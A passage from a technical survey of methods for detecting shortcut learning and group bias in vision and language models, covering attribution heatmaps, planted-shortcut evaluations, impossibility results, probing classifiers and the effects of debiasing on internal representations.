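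Blond hair and wavy hair were about equally correlated with sex, but blond hair had a heatmap score of 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65. Serianni and colleagues then retrained the network with different correlations between hair and sex in the data. Of the two scores, only the one for wavy hair changed with the correlation. They infer that some unlabelled feature links blond hair to sex, and suggest that methods that rebalance the groups might not handle it well. However, group DRO greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the same task in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

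Heatmaps can also overlap just because two features are in the same place. The heatmaps for eyeglasses and sex had an overlap score of 0.86, even though the two labels are only weakly correlated. When Serianni and colleagues trained a network to predict sex using only pictures of people with glasses, its heatmap highlighted the mouth instead of the eyes. The original network had probably used different features in the same part of the face. A heatmap shows where a feature is, but not whether the model uses its colour, shape or texture.

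### SpRAy: grouping many heatmaps

Both Attention-IoU and the share inside a region require someone to choose what to measure. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is meant to find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it. It groups similar heatmaps, on the assumption that images with similar heatmaps share a decision strategy:

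1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair is and connect the similar ones in a graph.
4. Look for clusters in the graph, using the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from it. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated clusters.
5. Have a person inspect the clusters and decide what each strategy is.

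Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses accurately on the test set. They found that the classifier used four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two relied on a copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed even though the dataset was widely used.

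They confirmed the finding by editing the images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". They also tested a neural network trained for the same task. Both models had excellent test scores, but removing the tag barely changed the network's prediction, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

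SpRAy showed that the neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to the edges of pictures to make them square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding usually continued a plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Someone who looks at only a few heatmaps can easily miss a shortcut that appears in only some of the images. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing no tagged pictures. If a shortcut appears in 1% of pictures, even a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

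Some shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the intended feature. On a tissue slide, for example, a hospital's colour cast covers the cells the model should rely on. Delzer and Bender note that SpRAy can cluster relevance scores from a deeper layer instead, where different units may represent colour and texture. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional chart, so that a person can spot the clusters. That person still has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common. SpRAy also did poorly on the small, rare groups in Delzer and Bender's comparison.

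### Do heatmaps change when a model becomes fairer?

If debiasing stops a model from using a protected attribute, attribution to that attribute should fall. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues tested this on CelebA in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise smiling and treated wearing a necktie as the protected attribute. A necktie is a proxy for sex and fits inside a rectangle, whereas signs of sex itself are spread over the whole face. They varied the correlation between neckties and smiling from 0 to 0.8 in the training data and removed the correlation from the test data.

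They then applied five debiasing methods to the trained network:

- Threshold optimisation is the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.
- Two forms of adversarial fine-tuning, which the study calls ZhangAL and SavaniAFT, retrain the network to improve fairness.
- A-ClArC and RR-ClArC treat the necktie as the shortcut to correct.

To compare the heatmaps before and after debiasing, the researchers measured the share of relevance inside the necktie rectangle, the average fall in relevance per pixel there, and the proportion of the rectangle's pixels where relevance fell. They also tested whether the average fall across images was greater than zero, at a significance level of 0.01.

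Most of the methods narrowed the equalised-odds gap, and ZhangAL, which is trained to do so, narrowed it most. ZhangAL also did well on most of the heatmap measures. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC have no fairness objective, but they also reduced the gap and shifted relevance away from the necktie. Both lowered accuracy. The conclusions were the same when hats replaced neckties and when integrated gradients replaced LRP.

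The study presents these results as charts without exact values. The charts in the workshop version by Sztukiewicz and colleagues show accuracy between roughly 75% and 90%, an equalised-odds gap of up to about 0.5, and at most about a quarter of the relevance on the necktie.

RR-ClArC changed the average heatmaps most clearly, almost eliminating relevance around the necktie in three of the four combinations of necktie and smile. The exception was people who wore a necktie and were not smiling, the group for which the original network's heatmaps highlighted the necktie most. The correction therefore seems to have been least complete for the group that most needed it.

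Threshold optimisation necessarily left the heatmaps unchanged, because they explain the network's score and the method changes only the threshold that turns the score into a decision. Cruz and Hardt's experiments on census data showed that adjusting thresholds can achieve equalised odds as effectively as other methods. A model's decisions can therefore become fairer by this criterion while its scores depend on the protected attribute exactly as before.

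Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and attention to the protected attribute are linked in both directions. Their results support a narrower claim, that methods which retrain the network tended to improve fairness and reduce this attention in this task. The heatmap measures could also be misleading, except for the share of relevance inside the rectangle. LRP scores sum to the network's output, so if debiasing makes the outputs smaller, relevance can fall everywhere, including on the necktie. Unless the heatmaps are first put on a common scale, the share inside the rectangle is better evidence that attention has shifted, because it compares the necktie with the rest of the image.

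## How reliable is feature attribution at finding shortcuts?

A heatmap that highlights a chest tube is evidence of a shortcut only if the heatmap of a model that ignored the tube would look different. Researchers can't check this for an ordinary model, because they don't know for certain what it relies on. They therefore plant a shortcut in the training data. They train one model on the altered data and another on clean data, confirm that only the first relies on the shortcut, and then compare the two models' explanations.

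### Tests with planted shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network still named the animal that went with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut. They compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the relevance on the background. Their measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

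Most methods therefore highlighted the background. But this comparison included no network that ignored the background, so it did not measure false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added that control in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a background blur that people do not readily notice. Each shortcut marked a single class. In hand X-rays used to judge bone age, for example, the tag appeared on the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. The other tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog.

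To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they took images that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the shortcut, and counted how many switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class. They then measured three things:

- Known shortcut: how closely the relying model's heatmap, on an image with the shortcut, matches a map of the shortcut alone. A good method scores high.
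- False alarm: how closely the clean model's heatmap on such an image matches the same map. A good method scores low.
- Unknown shortcut: how similar the two models' heatmaps are on images without the shortcut. A high score means that the heatmaps give no warning.

The table shows the first two measures for the hospital tag. Each cell gives the relying model's score, then the clean model's.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
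|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Heatmaps for the models that rely on the tag highlight it, but so do heatmaps for the clean models, and the differences are often small. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag more closely in the clean model than in the model that relied on it. Someone who saw only the clean model's heatmap could easily conclude that the model used the tag.

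The blur was still harder to find, with no method scoring above 0.35 on the known-shortcut measure in any of the three tasks, even on images that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no reliable warning of unknown shortcuts, though their numbers are less clear-cut. On hand X-rays without the tag, the two models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak similarity on the study's scale. However, a developer usually can't see this difference, because they have one model and no clean copy to compare it with. An odd-looking heatmap of a hand also doesn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

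Two small tests gave conflicting results on whether a heatmap can reveal a shortcut that is missing from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner. On pictures without the square, the GradCAM heatmap still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a gradient map, possibly because when a marker always sits in the same place, its absence is also a clue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a patch marked pictures of sheep, and the network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. GradCAM did not reveal the patch's role in this error, but tracing the error back to the training images did.

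The 2022 study also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a model's output responds to a user-chosen concept, represented as a direction in the model's activations. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the models that relied on a shortcut from the clean ones. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. A variant proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

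Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the test image had the tag, the ranking placed more tagged images near the top for a model that relied on the tag than for one that didn't, but someone has to think to choose a tagged test image. A common quality check for such rankings is the share of top images that belong to the correct class. This share increased when the model relied on a shortcut.

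### Heatmaps highlight whatever stands out

One explanation for why a clean model's heatmap would highlight a tag is that attribution follows the visually striking parts of an image, whatever the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

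Only the first network learned the watermark as a shortcut. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, while the network trained on the balanced version stayed at about 0.89 on every test set. Yet all five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark for all three networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3%. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

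Some of this attribution may be correct. The network trained without watermarks was less accurate on images that had one, so the watermark did affect its output. The balanced network may need to process the watermark to discount it and recover the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. In both cases the heatmap could reflect real influence on the output without indicating a shortcut.

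Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as the study behind the best-known success of heatmaps, the discovery that a horse classifier used a copyright tag in the pictures. Given their results, the heatmaps alone would be weak evidence that the classifier used the tag, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed it by editing the images.

Kang and colleagues test vision transformers by removing one image patch at a time instead of using gradient heatmaps, so their scores measure changes in the model's output. Their method can still raise false alarms because it treats everything outside an object's bounding box as irrelevant. The ImageNet classes with the highest scores included space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls, which can be so small that they fill only one patch. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few of the plants. Kang and colleagues did not deliberately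 introduce any shortcuts, so their results give no error rate.

### What people do with explanations

An accurate explanation is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated-gradient heatmaps, it was 3 for both models.

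Participants were much firmer about a model trained on wrong labels, which received ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They mostly cited its wrong predictions as their reason, not its heatmaps. Relying on predictions may make shortcuts hard to find, because a model that uses one is usually right on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on predictions when they cannot judge the answers themselves.

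The 2022 study recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
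| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered their rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, which is neutral. Training-point ranking lowered the clean model's rating just as much. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation scores rated the shortcut model negatively.

More recent studies suggest that better explanations would solve only part of the problem. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people tried to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct explanations, only some did much better than chance. *When more precision is worse* (2026) asked people to judge models from concept-based explanations. Participants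 seemed indifferent to whether a model used irrelevant features in addition to the relevant ones, and their ratings even favoured models that used irrelevant features in place of relevant ones.

### Can a machine read the explanations better?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 50% means it found no useful information in the explanations.

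The experiments used simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, accuracy was 72% to 83% on the flat shapes of dSprites and 99% to 100% on the coloured scenes of 3dshapes. On 3dshapes, it stayed above 98% even for images that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. People could see nothing in those heatmaps to suggest a problem.

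Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the 2022 study. On a toy task, the known-shortcut measure gave perfect artificial heatmaps a score of 1.000 and pure noise 0.965. The classifier separated the two clearly, with 82% accuracy for perfect heatmaps and 51% for noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so SSIM evidently depends a good deal on the kind of image. Their SSIM scores are therefore safer for comparing two models on the same images than as absolute grades.

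The heatmaps seem to contain more information than people extract from them, which is encouraging for automated reading. But the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect. A developer who knew the shortcut well enough to train those networks could test for it directly. The experiments did not test whether the classifier could detect kinds of shortcut missing from its training data, which it would need to do to find an unknown one. It might also have detected some other side effect of training the networks on altered images.

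A language model needs no such training set, because it already has general knowledge of what a knee or a hospital tag looks like. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, used GPT-4o, which can read images, to inspect the heatmaps of smaller networks:

1. Select the training images on which the network is most confident, since shortcuts tend to be easy to learn.
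2. Compute a SHAP-based heatmap for each and divide its positive scores into regions.
3. Give GPT-4o the image, its label, the regions and an expert's description of the class, and ask whether each region is relevant.
4. Retrain the network with the "right for the right reasons" penalty on the regions judged irrelevant.

In one example, the method flagged a hospital tag in a knee X-ray. Koebler and colleagues report that retraining reduced reliance on shortcuts in artificial and real data.

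However, GPT-4o judges only whether a region is medically relevant, and relies on the heatmap to tell whether the network uses it. If heatmaps also highlight tags in networks that ignore them, GPT-4o will flag those tags too. This matters little for retraining, because penalising a region that the network already ignores should change little, but an audit would wrongly conclude that the network uses a shortcut. The method also separates regions only by position, so it cannot isolate a colour cast or a blur that covers the relevant part of the image.

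### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that part of the difficulty lies in the mathematics of the scores. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients:

- A method is complete if the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
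- It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose someone sees only these scores and wants to know whether small changes to one feature would change the output. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a real effect, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting no effect, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the scores:

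specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for both. The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously, and its baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine either behaviour near the input with any simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and attribution works for them.

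A function f of one feature shows why the theorem holds. If the feature's actual value is 2 and its baseline is 0, completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(2) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves near 2.

| Function | Score at x = 2 | Change in output from x = 2 to x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 everywhere | 1 | +0.05 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls at the same rate | 0 | −0.1 |
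| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |

A feature with a score of 1 may or may not have an effect, and the same is true of a feature with a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use the first function as an example of the plain gradient failing, but its gradient of zero at x = 2 correctly describes the effect of small changes. Integrated gradients instead measure what would happen here if the feature went all the way back to the baseline.

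The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution might work better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and checked whether attribution scores identified the features that the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so attribution may be better at identifying a large object, such as a chest tube, than these results suggest.

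Their alternative is to repeatedly change the features and rerun the model. Under an assumption about how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to test ten pixels with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, unless someone already has a particular change in mind, such as erasing the whole watermark.

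### The parameter-randomisation test

An easier check tests only whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same can't reveal anything the network has learned. The gradient of a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ passes this test, because it is (w₁, w₂) and so changes whenever the weights do.

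Gradients and GradCAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several layers were randomized, their heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, but the ranking of the signed scores no longer matched the original. The outline remains because the formula multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline, which carries the image's shapes into the heatmap. In a companion test that retrains the network on shuffled labels, the integrated-gradient maps also looked plausible enough to mislead an analyst.

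In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues object to ranking methods by this test. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get the best score, because its heatmaps would never resemble each other. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers do not respond to a plain lake surface, an accurate heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation and LRP outperformed several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered the highlighted regions and measured how far the prediction fell. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

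*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer architecture, a modified vision transformer, and found that its heatmaps changed substantially when its parameters were randomized. However, a method can pass the test and still be poor at detecting shortcuts. The plain gradient passed in 2018, but in the 2022 study it highlighted the hospital tag almost as strongly in clean models as in models that relied on the tag.

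### Uses that survive

Attribution works best when the developer already suspects a particular visible shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the suspected shortcut and explaining the output for the class the shortcut is thought to indicate. For the collapsed-lung model, the developer would choose X-rays that show a chest tube and explain the "collapsed lung" score. With concept activation, the developer has to name the tube as a concept and test it against the same class.

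Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a control, such as a network trained on data in which chest tubes are equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung. If heatmaps for the control and the original network highlight the tube equally, the original network's heatmap is not evidence of a shortcut.

Attribution can also suggest shortcuts that nobody suspected, as it did with the horse pictures. This works only if the shortcut is visible and appears in the images someone inspects, and even SpRAy did poorly on rare groups. Suggested shortcuts still need to be tested by editing the image and checking whether the prediction changes, which is what settled the horse case.

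## Is a model unfair or fragile if its activations reveal the group?

A heatmap can't isolate an attribute that has no particular place in an image, such as a hospital's colour cast or a person's sex. A probe can still test for such an attribute because it uses the model's activations instead of scoring regions of the input. But finding that the activations encode the attribute doesn't prove that the model uses it.

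### How to train and score a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its known weaknesses. The procedure is short:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run it on examples with known groups and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the group from those activations.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on examples left out of its training.

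A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 60% of the faces in a test set are women, a probe that always predicts "woman" scores 60%. Researchers can use the same number of examples from each group so that guessing gives 50%.

A probe's high accuracy may also reflect what the probe memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on parts of speech minus accuracy on the random tags.

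| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is the most accurate, but its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, because the probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones.

Memorisation can also affect probes for gender. A probe that predicts whether a job title is stereotypically male or female can memorise the answer for each title if there are only a few dozen. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) dealt with this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* by testing their probe on professions that were not in its training data.

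A weakness of control tasks is that they assume the activations contain nothing about the random tags, and so attribute success on those tags entirely to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually encode the word. The paper's own type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

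Description length offers another measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes account of how easily a probe learns the attribute, as well as how accurate it ends up. Imagine sending the group labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits them in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For n labels and K groups:

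compression = n log₂ K / bits sent

The numerator is the cost without any predictions, so a compression of 1 means that the activations were no help.

For example, the labels of 1,000 people in two groups take 1,000 bits to encode without a probe. Suppose a probe guesses for the first 100 labels and then gives the right group a probability of 0.9. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits, a compression of 4.2. If the probe guesses for the first 500 labels instead, the total is 576 bits and the compression is 1.7. The final accuracy is the same, but the group is much easier to read from the activations in the first case.

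In one of the paper's experiments, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173, so description length still distinguished the two tasks.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that does no better than chance may be the wrong kind of probe. Suppose a model has two activations, each equal to +1 or −1, and a person belongs to group A if the activations match and to group B if they differ. Neither activation predicts the group on its own, so a standard linear probe does no better than chance. A probe that can multiply the two is always right. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states formally that, in general, whether an attribute can be read depends on the family of probes as well as on the activations.

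In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict the writers' demographic attributes from the classifiers' activations. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, which suggested that the activations no longer encoded those attributes. But a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same activations, still predicted the attributes substantially better than chance, and this held across several tasks and attributes. A developer who wants to claim that group information is absent should therefore train several kinds of probe after freezing the model, and even then the claim covers only those probes.

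### Debiased models that encoded more of the bias

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually follows from it, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. The shortcut fails for pairs like "The judge thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the judge".

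They trained models with several debiasing methods and used a linear probe to predict whether a pair of sentences overlapped. The table includes product of experts, which Ravichander and colleagues also tested, and debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that a biased model already gets right. In every challenge pair, the two sentences overlap, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

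| Model | Accuracy on challenge pairs | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | – | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained only | – | 77.4% | 1.9 |
| Ordinary training on the task | 38.9% | 88.8% | 3.2 |
| Product of experts | 65.3% | 91.7% | 4.0 |
| Debiased focal loss | 74.0% | 93.0% | 4.9 |

Overlap was easiest to decode from the activations of the models that did best on the challenge pairs. For a related shortcut, in which the second sentence repeats part of the first, gains in robustness correlated at 0.63 with gains in decodability.

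If the readability of overlap in the activations measured how much a model relies on it, the debiased models should have had lower compression than the ordinary one. Perhaps a model has to detect overlap to discount it, much as a network may need to process a watermark to ignore it. The experiments did not test this explanation, but their results make it hard to treat a successful probe as a sign that debiasing failed.

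### Replacing the head

Orgad and colleagues got a less reassuring result about gender in 2022. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from their biographies, and changed the training data in three ways. Scrubbing removes first names and gendered words. Subsampling drops biographies, and oversampling repeats them, until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women.

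For each occupation, they calculated the gap between women's and men's true positive rates. They measured bias as the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation, so a high value means the model's errors follow the stereotypes. They then froze each backbone, trained a new head on the original, unbalanced biographies and measured the bias again.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias with original head | Bias with new head |
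|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to remove more than half of the bias, but most of it returned with the new head. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial and recommend compression as a warning sign. The subsampled model's compression was indeed close to that of the model without debiasing. In a further experiment, training only a head on subsampled data, over an unchanged pretrained backbone, was enough to get a bias of just 0.15.

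Compression is an imperfect warning sign, though. The scrubbed model had by far the lowest compression, yet its bias was about 0.70 with either head. A RoBERTa network with random parameters had a compression of 5.61, higher than the ordinary trained model, so gender can be easy to extract from a model that has learned nothing about it. Replacing the head also undid only part of the debiasing. On a measure related to calibration, the subsampled model rose only from 1.22 to 1.32 with its new head, while the model without debiasing scored more than 9.

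In *BiasFlow* (October 2026), Deng, Lin and Yang applied the same test to image networks trained for robustness. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. They froze each backbone, then trained one new head on the usual biased data and another on balanced data. They also trained a linear probe to predict sex.

Some of the networks had an extra penalty during training. For each hair colour c, it compares the average activations of men and women, μ(c, men) and μ(c, women), across all d activations:

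penalty = average over c of ‖μ(c, men) − μ(c, women)‖² / d

The first three columns of results give worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Original head | New head, biased data | New head, balanced data | Probe accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 36.5% | 81.3% | 93.4% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 81.3% | 92.5% |
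| DFR with penalty | 81.9% | 44.4% | 79.8% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Group DRO doubled worst-group accuracy, but a new head trained on biased data did about as badly on its backbone as on the ordinary one. The penalty raised the new head's worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1% and made sex harder to predict from the activations.

Deng and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the original Group DRO head used sex. The new head's poor accuracy and the probe's success are separate findings, and neither measures the original head. They also can't attribute the whole fall from 86.3% to 40.7% to sex, because a new head also differs in how it is optimised and how well it uses the information about hair. They don't claim to have erased sex from the activations. Groups with identical averages can still differ in other ways, and a probe accuracy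 of 72.2% shows that some information remained.

Their results also suggest that probe accuracy poorly predicts how a new head will behave. With the penalty, the probe predicted sex less accurately from the DFR backbone than from the Group DRO backbone, yet the new head did almost 20 points worse on the DFR backbone.

A model can keep a fairness gain after its head is replaced. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) penalises statistical dependence on the protected attribute during training. A new head trained only for accuracy kept 98.4% of the reduction in the gap between true positive rates on a set of tweets, and 92.2% on both a set of biographies and a CelebA task. This gap is a different measure from worst-group accuracy, so these figures don't contradict the Group DRO result, but they show that the outcome depends on how developers train the backbone.

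### When parity training makes the group easier to read

A fairness method can also make a network encode the group more strongly, because the network needs that information to meet the fairness criterion. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA with a penalty on the difference between two groups' average scores, which pushes the networks towards demographic parity. They tested 72 pairs of target and protected attribute, each at 12 penalty strengths. In 71 of the pairs, a linear probe for the protected attribute tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, probe accuracy rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

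If positive labels are more common in one group, a network can equalise the rates by raising scores in the other group, and for that it has to recognise who belongs to which. To test whether this was happening, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two heads on one backbone. One head, f, predicts the target, and the other, g, predicts the group as a number near 0 or 1. The decision is positive when this sum is above zero:

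F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

Suppose a₁ = 0.6, a₂ = −0.2 and two people both have f(x) = −0.1. The person in group 1 gets −0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.3 and a positive decision, while the person in group 0 gets −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 and a negative one. The formula works like a separate threshold for each group. Both heads are linear, so they can be merged into one, and the finished network looks like any other.

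With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this explicit model reproduced a parity-trained network's decisions about as well as retraining the network from a new random start would. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g(x) with the median value for the other group. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest "attractive" models, compared with roughly 7% after retraining. It changed few decisions for "smiling", where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 0.15 to 0.10.

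This is good evidence that the parity-trained networks used the group, although the researchers changed g(x) in a model that imitates those networks rather than in the networks themselves. The imitation is also not close enough to prove that the networks treated any particular person differently. Lohaus and colleagues claim only that some methods do this on some datasets. They argue that it could be unlawful in the United States, where employers may not use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. They did not analyse methods that try to remove the group from the activations, and full independence has its own drawbacks for accuracy and equalised odds.

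### Does encoding the group predict unfair results?

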